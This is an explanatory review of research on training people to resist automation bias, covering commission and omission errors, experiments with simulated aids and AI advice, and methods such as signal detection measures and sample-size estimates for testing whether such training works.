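# Training people against automation bias: what works and how long it lasts

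## What automation bias is and what training tries to change

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. People show it when they follow the aid's advice without checking, or when they assume nothing is wrong because the aid hasn't alerted them. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described the tendency under that name in 1996, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evidence of it in aviation, in the monitoring of automated systems and in medical diagnosis with AI. Training tries to get people to notice when the aid is wrong while still using it when it is right.

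A laboratory task from Berlin illustrates such a case. An engineering student supervises the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and other values in range automatically. When something breaks, a red alarm comes on and a diagnostic aid names the fault, such as a blocked or leaking valve. The student can check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. Most faults take two to four such readings to check, and each reading stays visible for ten seconds. Over two hours, the aid correctly diagnoses eighteen faults in a row, but on the nineteenth it names the wrong cause. The student starts the repair that fits the diagnosis and waits a minute for it to finish, but the alarm stays red. The student then has to control the failing subsystem by hand until the right repair is done.

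Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran this task with 56 students. Of the 42 who had an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. All the students had passed a test on the faults and their symptoms before the experiment, so ignorance of the system is a poor explanation for the errors. The experimenters had also told the aided students that the aid was not perfect and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

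### The terms

Those 18 students made a commission error, which means they followed wrong advice from an aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a student makes an omission error if the oxygen valve leaks, no alarm comes on, and the student does not notice the leak.

People make more omission errors with an aid than without one, so ordinary inattention can't fully explain these errors. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments. Eighty undergraduates did simulated flight tasks in which they kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and responded to gauges that strayed into a red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. People with the aid missed 2.44 of those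 six on average, and people without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and people followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Yet over all hundred events the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so training that simply discouraged people from using the aid would lose that gain.

Researchers who study AI tools more often speak of overreliance, which means accepting an aid's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning because the software was wrong last week is underrelying. Ibrahim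 and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. After a training course, participants may therefore report less trust but still accept the same wrong answers. They may also start rejecting everything, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for measuring both how often people catch an AI's errors and how often they leave its correct output alone.

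Complacency is checking or monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A student who needs three readings to confirm a diagnosis but opens only one is complacent, though nobody, including the student, will notice as long as the aid is right. Verification is checking the aid's output against information that does not come from the aid. Opening the flow meter counts as verification, but rereading the aid's message or asking a chatbot whether it is sure does not. The Berlin task measures verification as the share of the necessary readings that a person opened before sending the first repair order.

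Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an aid and how often it is right. Someone who expects an aid to be right nine times in ten is well calibrated if it is right that often. Skitka's flight task gives some reason for caution about making calibration the goal of training. The aid's directives were right 94 per cent of the time. Participants underestimated this, putting the figure at about 82 per cent, but still followed most of the wrong directives.

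### How a wrong recommendation gets through

A person who could have caught an automated aid's wrong advice may fail to check it, look at the right readings without taking in what they show, or see the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as overly relying on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which fits the third case best. That case seems to be the rarest. Manzey and colleagues stopped a simulation right after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Among eleven people who had made commission errors, meaning they had followed wrong advice, six had not checked fully, four had looked at the readings without taking them in, and one had known of the contradiction and overruled it.

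Eleven errors is a small sample, and the proportions could easily differ elsewhere. In their earlier experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. But another kind of study gives some support to the finding that people seldom discount what they have clearly seen. Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and stated how reliable each was. In one, a nuclear plant's computer called for an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the other way round. The students had no general preference for the computer. Their average choice was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They did lean towards whichever source told them to act, which is a different bias. The scenarios put both messages on the same page, so the students didn't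 have to look for the second one. Skitka argues that since the preference for the machine disappeared when the contrary evidence was in plain view, people in the flight tasks were probably failing to look for it.

Failure to check is also the part of automation bias that training has the most scope to change. Checking is a habit, and people do less of it when it takes more effort. In the Berlin task, students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a fault needed only two, but completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps when the check also required test interventions in the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people annotating data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort. Training can make checking quicker by teaching people which readings are decisive,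 and it can convince them that the effort is sometimes worthwhile.

Looking at a reading without taking it in is harder to correct through training. Three of the four people in that group remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading they had opened was much lower. They had already checked, as the instructor asked, so a rule to "always check" would not have helped them. Training might work better if it made people commit to something about the reading, for example by stating the value they expect before they open it, though this is a conjecture based on the mechanism, not a finding.

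Telling people how reliable each source is could plausibly change the minds of those who see the contradiction and overrule it, because Skitka's students used such information when they had it. But there may be too few of these people for it to matter much. None of this deals with omission errors, because a person who has learned to check every recommendation has nothing to check when the aid is silent. To catch these errors, people have to monitor regularly without any prompt on the screen.

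### Kinds of training, and what is not training

The interventions that researchers have tried fall into a handful of families:

- Instruction and warnings tell people that the aid errs, how often it errs, or that people in general lean on such aids too much. A warning can be a single sentence.
- Practice with failures has people work with an aid that is wrong on purpose. They then meet their first failure (the first error after a run of correct outputs) in a place where it costs nothing.
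- Feedback shows people their own record, such as how many wrong suggestions they accepted and how many right ones they turned down.
- General reasoning training teaches about biases of judgment at large, in the hope that someone who has learned to question a first impression will also question a machine's. It is a form of debiasing, a word for any training or technique meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment.
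- Teaching a checking procedure gives people steps to carry out: which readings to open for which fault or, with a chatbot, which claims to look up and where.

All of these change the person using the aid. The main alternative on which an organisation could spend the same money is interface design, which changes the aid itself. One example, called a cognitive forcing function, is a screen that withholds the AI's recommendation until the user has entered their own decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces overreliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested another design, in which users comparing faces see the pictures and the advice at different times. A design affects everyone who uses the aid, trained or not, for as long as it stays in place. Training could in principle carry over to the next aid a person uses,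 but only if they remember it.

Training and display design sometimes overlap. "Decide before you look at the advice" can be a rule that people learn or one that the screen enforces. A warning is training when it is given in the introductory session, but part of the display when it appears beside every recommendation. The distinction is still useful because the two can have different effects, even within one experiment. In an early study by Skitka, adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen directive had no effect, while a short explanation of automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors.

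Changing the design of the aid does not reliably prevent automation bias either. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions to take, and one that carried them out once the student confirmed. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 36 and 50 per cent of each group followed it, and the groups did not differ significantly.

Ibrahim and colleagues divide the causes of overreliance on language models into characteristics of the model, the design of the system around it, and factors in the user. Training users can address only the user factors, and only some of those. When a task demands more than people have time or capacity to process, they may accept the output without checking it, regardless of what they have learned.

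### The disagreement about training

The best-known verdict on training against automation bias is negative. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Its explanation is that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so people pay less attention to the system that seems to work without them. If that is right, telling people about the bias might do little, because they would still have the other tasks to do.

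Yet studies before and after the review have produced contrary results. Skitka's explanation of the bias had reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), people who had experienced missed alarms during practice later made fewer omission errors but as many commission errors as before. Two years after the review, Manzey and colleagues reported fewer commission errors among people who had already seen the aid fail once. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that stressing an AI's risk of error, more than its accuracy, made people less inclined to follow its wrong suggestions in a medical classification task. Even with a warning, though, people who had AI support made more errors than people who worked without it.

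Manzey is an author of both the review and two of the experiments that seem to contradict it. Part of the disagreement depends on what "prevented" means. The experiments contradict the review if it means that training is useless, but they agree with it if it means only that no training abolishes the bias, because some of the people in them went on making errors after the intervention. Current writers use both ideas rather loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, calls automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue" and lists officers' lack of training in AI among the factors that make it more likely. Someone deciding whether to pay for a course needs more detail than either reading gives: how many errors the training removes, whether they include kinds of error that weren't practised, and how many return within a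 few months.

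## How to test whether a training worked

Checking whether staff attended a course is much easier than checking whether it changed what they do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe both kinds of evidence for the European AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk systems should remain aware of automation bias. An auditor could tick a box saying the overseer "has received adequate training". Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether they catch its errors. The experiment takes money and people who know how to run one, but unlike the ticked box, it can show that a course doesn't work.

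A sound experiment has five parts:

1. Assign people at random to the training or to an untrained comparison group.
2. Give everyone both right and wrong advice.
3. Record what people check as well as what they decide.
4. Test after a delay.
5. Test on a task that the training did not practise.

### The comparison group

A study needs an untrained group to show that a course caused an improvement, because people get better at a task just by doing it. Manzey and colleagues report that in the Berlin life-support simulation, students who never had an aid diagnosed 87 per cent of the faults correctly in the first 40-minute block and averaged 91 per cent over the next three. If those students had taken a course after the first block, researchers comparing only their scores before and after it would have credited the course with that gain. Testing only trained people reveals even less. One trial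 of AI-trained physicians did this, so it can show that such physicians still follow wrong advice, but not whether the training made them less likely to.

The meaning of a result also depends on what the comparison group gets. In the missed-alarm experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the experimenters warned both groups that the aid could fail, but only one group experienced failures during practice. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of adding that practice to a warning. An organisation that currently does nothing can't use it to estimate how much it would gain from either. If the comparison group gets no training at all, the trained group also gets more hours on the system and more attention from an instructor. Giving the comparison group a course of equal length on something else controls for both.

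A comparison group that works without the aid is useful when nobody knows how hard the aid's errors are to spot. Manzey and colleagues tested some students without an aid, and nearly all of them diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so the fault was not too difficult. If they had done as badly as the students with an aid, the remedy would have been to teach the task better.

### Right advice as well as wrong

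A study that gives people only wrong advice can't show whether training has taught them to recognise errors or just to reject advice more often. Suppose that people accept 95 per cent of an aid's right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice before training. Training A changes these figures to 93 and 40 per cent, and training B changes them to 78 and 40 per cent. The study would rate the two trainings as equally good, even though people reject more of the right advice after training B.

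Signal detection theory separates these two things. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it for the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it for advice-taking. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. With H and F for the two rates, the index of discrimination is

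d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. Before training, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.39. A second index, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the general tendency to accept or reject. It is negative when people lean towards accepting.

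Accuracy also depends on how often the aid is right. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and there are only two possible answers, accuracy is 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F), where H is the share of correct advice people follow and F is the share of wrong advice they follow. The second term counts rejections of wrong advice as correct because, with two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one.

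| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 89.5% |
| After training A | 93% | 40% | 1.73 | −0.61 | 89.7% |
| After training B | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.26 | 76.2% |

Both trainings remove a third of the overreliance. In a thousand decisions, each prevents 20 errors of following wrong advice. But training A causes 18 new errors of rejecting right advice, while training B causes 153. Training B would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did nearly eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

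Accuracy alone would also mislead. Someone who accepted all the aid's advice would score 90 per cent, higher than any row of the table, and training A hardly changes accuracy even though it clearly improves discrimination. A training's effect on accuracy also depends on the aid. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, training A would raise accuracy with any aid that is right less than 91 per cent of the time, but training B would do so only with an aid that is right less than 54 per cent of the time. A report on a training should therefore give both acceptance rates, so that readers can work out the effect for their own aid.

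*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a pattern close to training B's, though the experiment tested ways of presenting advice, not a training. It asked 400 online participants to solve logic questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from the language model GPT-4o. One version of the estimation advice left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the suggested number themselves. With this version, people moved at all towards advice that would have helped them in 67 per cent of cases, down from 91 per cent with the ordinary advice. For unhelpful advice, the share fell from 85 to 57 per cent. People therefore relied on the advice less but were no better at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 0.26 for the incomplete version and 0.30 for the ordinary one.

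Bo and colleagues instead summarised reliance by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. In the jar task, that ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.18, but the change was not statistically significant. In the invented example, it would rise from 1.58 to 1.95 after training B, so a training that lowers accuracy by 13 points would look like an improvement. Researchers should choose their index before they see the data and always publish the two rates behind it.

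Studies still measure overreliance more often than underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported a rate of overreliance and eight a rate of underreliance, although about ten used a newer pair of measures that covers both. Underreliance is common enough to matter. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues estimate that people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A course that made such people more suspicious of AI could easily make their decisions worse.

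Those figures come from comparing people's own answers with the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which lets a researcher tell those who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. But Bo and colleagues point out that answering first can make people think harder about the advice. If staff normally see the advice as soon as they open a case, a test that asks for their own answer first may understate how much they overrely on it at work.

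### What people checked, and what they say about trust

If a study records only decisions, researchers can't tell whether participants checked the aid's advice in the trials where it was right, which are usually most of the trials. When participants reject wrong advice, their decisions alone don't show whether they found the contradiction or were just feeling suspicious.

The verification score, which comes from the Berlin task, measures how thoroughly a person checks a diagnosis. The tester lists in advance the readings needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis, and the score is the share of those readings that the person opened before acting. Someone who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. For a chatbot's answer, the list might be the claims the answer depends on, and the score would be the share that the person looked up in another source.

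The list should include only indispensable readings. Manzey and colleagues kept two versions, one with every reading that could be useful and one with only the indispensable ones. Over the session, students opened fewer of the useful readings but still opened about 93 per cent of the indispensable ones. They had mostly learned what they could safely skip, but on the longer list this looks like growing complacency.

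It is less clear how well the score predicts errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who eventually caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the nine earlier faults, and those who missed it had opened 49 per cent. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many necessary readings they opened. Those who noticed the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others continued at their usual pace. It makes sense to log the time per reading too, because a training could raise the score just by teaching people to click through the list.

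For omission errors, the tester has to measure how often people look at the system while everything seems fine. Bahner and colleagues counted the readings people requested per minute during the two minutes before each fault.

Questionnaires about trust or confidence are easier to run than these tests, but they are a poor substitute. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* reports that in the 88-person Berlin experiment, trust fell sharply among people whose aid failed at the start of the session, then recovered gradually over about twenty correct diagnoses. Their checking did not drop back in the same way. They went on opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among people who hadn't seen a failure. Trust ratings alone would have suggested that the effect was wearing off.

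On the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants' confidence rose more when they had relied wrongly, by taking bad advice or refusing good advice, than when they had relied appropriately. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an aid appropriately. A questionnaire is still useful for measuring calibration if it includes a question about how often people think the aid is right, not just how much they trust it.

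### The first failure and the size of the study

People also learn from wrong advice during a test that the aid can be wrong, so the first failure gives the cleanest measure of a training. When the aid in the missed-alarm experiment first failed to report a fault, 80 per cent of the people who had only been warned about such failures missed the fault, against 18 per cent of those who had met them in practice. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The people who had only been warned had apparently learned from the first failure much of what the others had learned in practice. Averaging the two results would have reduced the difference between the groups from 62 percentage points to about 33.

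The trouble is that each person has only one first failure, and it yields a single yes or no. Studies that rely on it need a lot of people. Suppose 20 per cent of untrained people follow the first wrong recommendation, and the training is expected to reduce this to 5 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real), the number of people per group is

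n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Other standard approximations give between 70 and 76 people per group, and one with a correction for small counts gives 88. If the training only halves the error rate, from 20 to 10 per cent, the study needs about 197 per group.

Few experiments in this field are that large. Manzey and colleagues compared 44 people who had experienced an earlier failure with 44 who had not, and found error rates of 4.5 per cent (two people) and 20.4 per cent (nine people). A study of that size would detect a true fall from 20 to 5 per cent only about six times in ten. One more error in the experienced group would have left the result just short of significance on the same kind of test they used. The effect may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. A rough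 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

A test needs fewer people if its wrong advice misleads more of the untrained group. If 40 per cent of that group follow it and training reduces this to 10 per cent, the same formula gives 29 people per group. In the experiments with the Berlin simulation and its predecessors, the share of people making a commission error ranged from about 20 to 75 per cent, so the wrong advice is worth trying on a few untrained people before choosing the study's size.

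A trainee's response to the first failure is also weak evidence about that trainee. If 20 per cent of untrained people miss a planted error, four out of five would pass without any course, so a certificate based on one such error would mean very little. Giving each person more trials in which the aid is wrong would help and would allow an individual d′, but after the first one people know that the aid fails. A reasonable compromise is to make the first failure the main outcome, use the verification score as a second measure because every trial contributes to it, and report later failures separately.

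### After a delay and on another task

A study that tests people only at the end of the course can't show whether the training changed their behavior lastingly or only made them more attentive that day. Most of the evidence comes from such studies. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their own sessions compress into a few hours what takes months or years at work.

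A delayed test is hard to add because anyone who sees the aid fail for the first time in the immediate test can't have that experience again later. One solution is to split both groups, testing half of each immediately and the other half later, which takes 292 people at 73 per cell. Another, which needs fewer people, is to give only correct advice in the immediate test, compare the verification scores, and save the wrong advice for the delayed test. The untrained group also has to be tested at the delay. If its members have used the aid in the meantime, they may have learned from its failures on their own, and the trained group may have lost its advantage even if it has forgotten nothing.

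The last part of the design is a task that people did not practise in training. Without it, a study can't show whether they learned to check the aid's output or only learned which error to expect. Practice with missed alarms, for example, did not reduce commission errors, even with the same aid. A thorough test would include a new kind of error from the familiar aid and then a different aid on a different task.

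A measure that involves no training can also work on one task and not on another. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, some of the advice came with a reminder to verify the information. On the logic questions, the ratio of right to wrong advice that participants accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the reminder. When the same participants estimated the contents of the jars, the reminder did not improve the ratio by a statistically significant amount. If the experiment had included only the logic questions, the reminder would have seemed more widely effective than it was.

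### Knowing that it is a test

People who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than they are at work. Bo and colleagues note that their own participants could have guessed that the study was about their reliance on the model. A comparison group doesn't fully solve the problem. Both groups know they are being observed, but people who have just taken a course on automation bias also know what kind of mistake to look for. Some of the difference between the groups may come from trained participants guessing the purpose of the test.

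Testers can make the purpose of a test less obvious. Reichenbach and colleagues told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, but some sessions ended after one and none went beyond four, so participants couldn't tell which block would be the last and prepare for a trick in it. Manzey and colleagues add, in a longer account of the experiment, that they hid the question about trust in the aid among 18 questions about various parts of the system. It also helps to give a long run of correct advice before the aid's first failure, and to have someone other than the instructor run the test. The most realistic option is to plant wrong advice in people's ordinary work without telling them when, provided that someone can stop the error before it does damage.

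## Warning people and telling them how often the aid errs

The simplest training is a warning before people start work. Experimenters have explained automation bias to people, told them the aid's error rate, or just said that the aid isn't perfect. The results range from halving people's errors to no measurable change.

### Explaining automation bias to students and pilots

Skitka compared three sets of instructions in the simulated flight tasks described earlier. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The monitoring aid again gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The experimenters told the first group that it could check the aid's directives against these instruments, and they told the second group that it had to. They also ordered the third group to verify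 every directive, warned it that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

The first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Explaining the bias and ordering people to verify reduced commission errors by about a third. People who had just heard the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, even though the same screen showed accurate gauges.

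The evidence that the explanation added anything to the order to verify is weaker. Skitka reports that the third group did significantly better than each of the others, based on an F value of 12.80 (the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them). But the published means and standard deviations, with 32 solo performers or pairs in each group, give an F of only about 3.8. At that value, the third group still differs reliably from the first, but its lead over the second could be due to chance.

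The instructions had no significant effect on omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version, reports the same result. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and working in pairs didn't help either.

This is most likely because people can check a wrong directive when it appears, but have no cue to check when the aid stays silent. The third group had learned that they should watch the instruments even when the aid was quiet, but this meant repeatedly looking away from the target they were tracking with the joystick. That fits the 2010 review's account of tasks competing for attention.

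The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect on omission errors. The students made fewer omission errors than commission errors to begin with, and the number they made varied a lot. An experiment of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if training had removed about two thirds of the omission errors. It could easily have missed a reduction of one third, which is what it found for commission errors.

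Instructions have had less effect on professional pilots than on students. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose main instruments are computer screens, fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. The experimenters tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is a poor test of whether a warning worked.

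In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and others reported a cockpit simulator study that tested whether explaining automation bias to professional two-person crews reduced it. Neither this training nor prompts to verify the automation had any effect.

These studies partly support the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The pilot results and the omission errors support it. But among the students, an explanation lasting a few minutes cut commission errors from 64 to 43 per cent of opportunities, and a study with fewer crews could easily miss an effect of that size. An explanation is therefore still worth including in a course, though the review gives good reason not to rely on it alone.

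### Stating the error rate

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on a much simpler task. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. After passing a practice round, they diagnosed 60 pictures with a simulated AI's diagnosis displayed above each one. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on ten, and those ten all had the same mix of colours (40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones in the first experiment). It made no errors in the first ten pictures, so that people wouldn't start with a bad impression of it. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

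The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The experimenters had rounded up the real error rate of 16.7 per cent. The table shows how often people in this experiment and the two that followed misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong.

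| Experiment | What people read beforehand | People | Errors with the AI's wrong advice | Errors on the same kind of picture, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
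| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The students who read "20% wrong" made fewer than half as many errors as those who read nothing. The warning didn't make them reject good advice, as every group's error rate was below 2 per cent on the pictures that the AI got right. The uninformed students followed the wrong advice more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, while the students who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as they were at the start.

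The statistical support is weaker than these averages suggest. The main analysis, which tracked errors across both halves of the assisted phase and the unassisted phase, found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.024). But half the students had learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for no obvious reason they made more errors than the other half, who had learned the reverse. When Vicente and Matute took this into account in an analysis of the assisted phase alone, the effect of the message was not quite significant (p = 0.068). It was further from significance in the unassisted phase (p = 0.129).

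The evidence that the wording matters is even weaker. Vicente and Matute argue for stressing the risk of error because the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group in the second half of the assisted phase, while the "80% correct" group did not. But one comparison can be significant and the other not even if the two messages have the same effect. When they compared the two messages directly, they found no significant difference (p = 0.997 after correction for multiple comparisons).

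Vicente and Matute review earlier experiments on wording, which had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a target letter among other letters using an aid. People used the aid differently when told it was "80% correct" than when told it was "20% incorrect". Kim and Song (2023) gave people AI advice on a desert survival problem. Any statement about the AI's performance made them less likely to accept its recommendations, but the wording made no difference. There is no harm in a course saying how often the aid is wrong rather than how often it is right, but this choice probably won't help much.

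### A general warning, tried twice

In their second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute left out the percentage. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and wrong. This general warning cut errors when the AI's advice was wrong from about 30 to 17 per cent, and the benefit lasted into the phase without the AI. Afterwards, 93 per cent of the people who had read the warning said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, compared with 82 per cent of the others.

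The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning and 243 new participants. This time, people misclassified 32 per cent of the pictures on which the AI was wrong if they had read the warning and 35 per cent if they had not, which is not a significant difference. A third group, which read the warning but had no help from the AI, misclassified 4 per cent of the same pictures. Wrong advice therefore caused around 30 extra errors in every hundred such pictures, and the warning prevented about three of them. Over all 60 pictures, people with the AI made roughly twice as many errors as people without it.

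Vicente and Matute infer that the warning helped after the AI was switched off, because people who had read it no longer differed significantly from those who had never had the AI, while people who hadn't read it still did. This inference has the same weakness as the one about wording, because the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other. The averages of 15 and 24 per cent are consistent with a benefit, and the second experiment found a similar gap, so the effect may be real.

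The second and third experiments used the same message and nearly the same procedure, so it makes more sense to pool their results than to count one success and one failure. A rough pooled estimate, weighted by each experiment's precision, is that the message reduced errors during the assisted phase by about 9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1 to 16). That is a real but modest benefit from one paragraph of text. People in these experiments could check the AI by looking at the picture under its label. Checking takes more effort in the Berlin simulation, where people have to open several readings, and a warning may not persuade them to do that.

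Other attempts have been no more successful. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work on telling people about a system's errors, including an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) on personnel selection with AI. They interpret this work as suggesting that such information may lead people to verify more, but say nobody has clearly shown that it protects the quality of their decisions. They also describe a study in which Vered and colleagues told participants that an AI's advice was not always correct and that they could overrule it. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations. In the Berlin experiments, a warning had much less effect than seeing the aid fail in practice.

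### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Chatbots often display a permanent disclaimer that users should check the answers. Unlike a briefing, the disclaimer is visible when users make a decision, but it appears whether the answer is right or wrong.

The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested in 2025 reminded people to verify the information because the model might not have their full context. On the logic questions, people who saw it accepted 44 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 56 per cent among those who saw the plain answers. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, 71 per cent against 66. The index of discrimination introduced earlier, d′, rose from about 0.26 to 0.70. With the disclaimer, participants' confidence also rose less when they took bad advice than when they took good advice, which neither of the other two interventions in the experiment achieved.

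When people estimated the contents of the jars, the disclaimer mostly made them less willing to adopt the model's number in full. When the advice was bad, the share who almost entirely adopted it fell significantly, from 32 to 21 per cent. When the advice was good, the share fell from 47 to 39 per cent, which was not significant. But people who saw the disclaimer moved at least slightly towards good advice as often as before.

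The result on the logic questions is encouraging but may not hold up. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted for three interventions. They did this once for the logic questions and three times for the jars, using a different definition of reliance each time. Of those twelve comparisons, only the one for the disclaimer on the logic questions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). About a hundred people saw the disclaimer, and each answered only two logic questions.

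It is also unclear what the disclaimer got people to do. The experimenters had asked them not to consult outside sources, and they couldn't ask the model further questions. At most, they could reread the question and think again. That may be enough for a logic puzzle, where the answer follows from the text, but rereading doesn't reveal how many chickpeas are in a jar. This might explain why the disclaimer improved people's judgment of the advice on one task but not the other. It also makes the result hard to compare with Skitka's, where the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect even though people could see the gauges.

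Bo and colleagues deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. A disclaimer on a chatbot that is nearly always right will mostly appear beside correct answers, and they note that people may learn to ignore it. They suggest that disclaimers may work best on new users and in tools that people use only occasionally, or if they appear only where errors are common.

### What a stated error rate can and cannot do

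An error rate tells people how often to expect a mistake, and so whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability e, a check exposes a wrong answer with probability q, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and a check costs k. Checking pays when

e × q × L > k

If a wrong repair wastes 30 minutes and a two-minute check catches nine errors in ten, checking saves time on average whenever the aid is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. Someone who believes that the aid errs in 2 per cent of cases would reasonably skip the check, so telling them that the true figure is 20 per cent gives them a reason to start checking. Telling people the true rate can also lead them to check less, if they had assumed 20 per cent and the true figure is 2.

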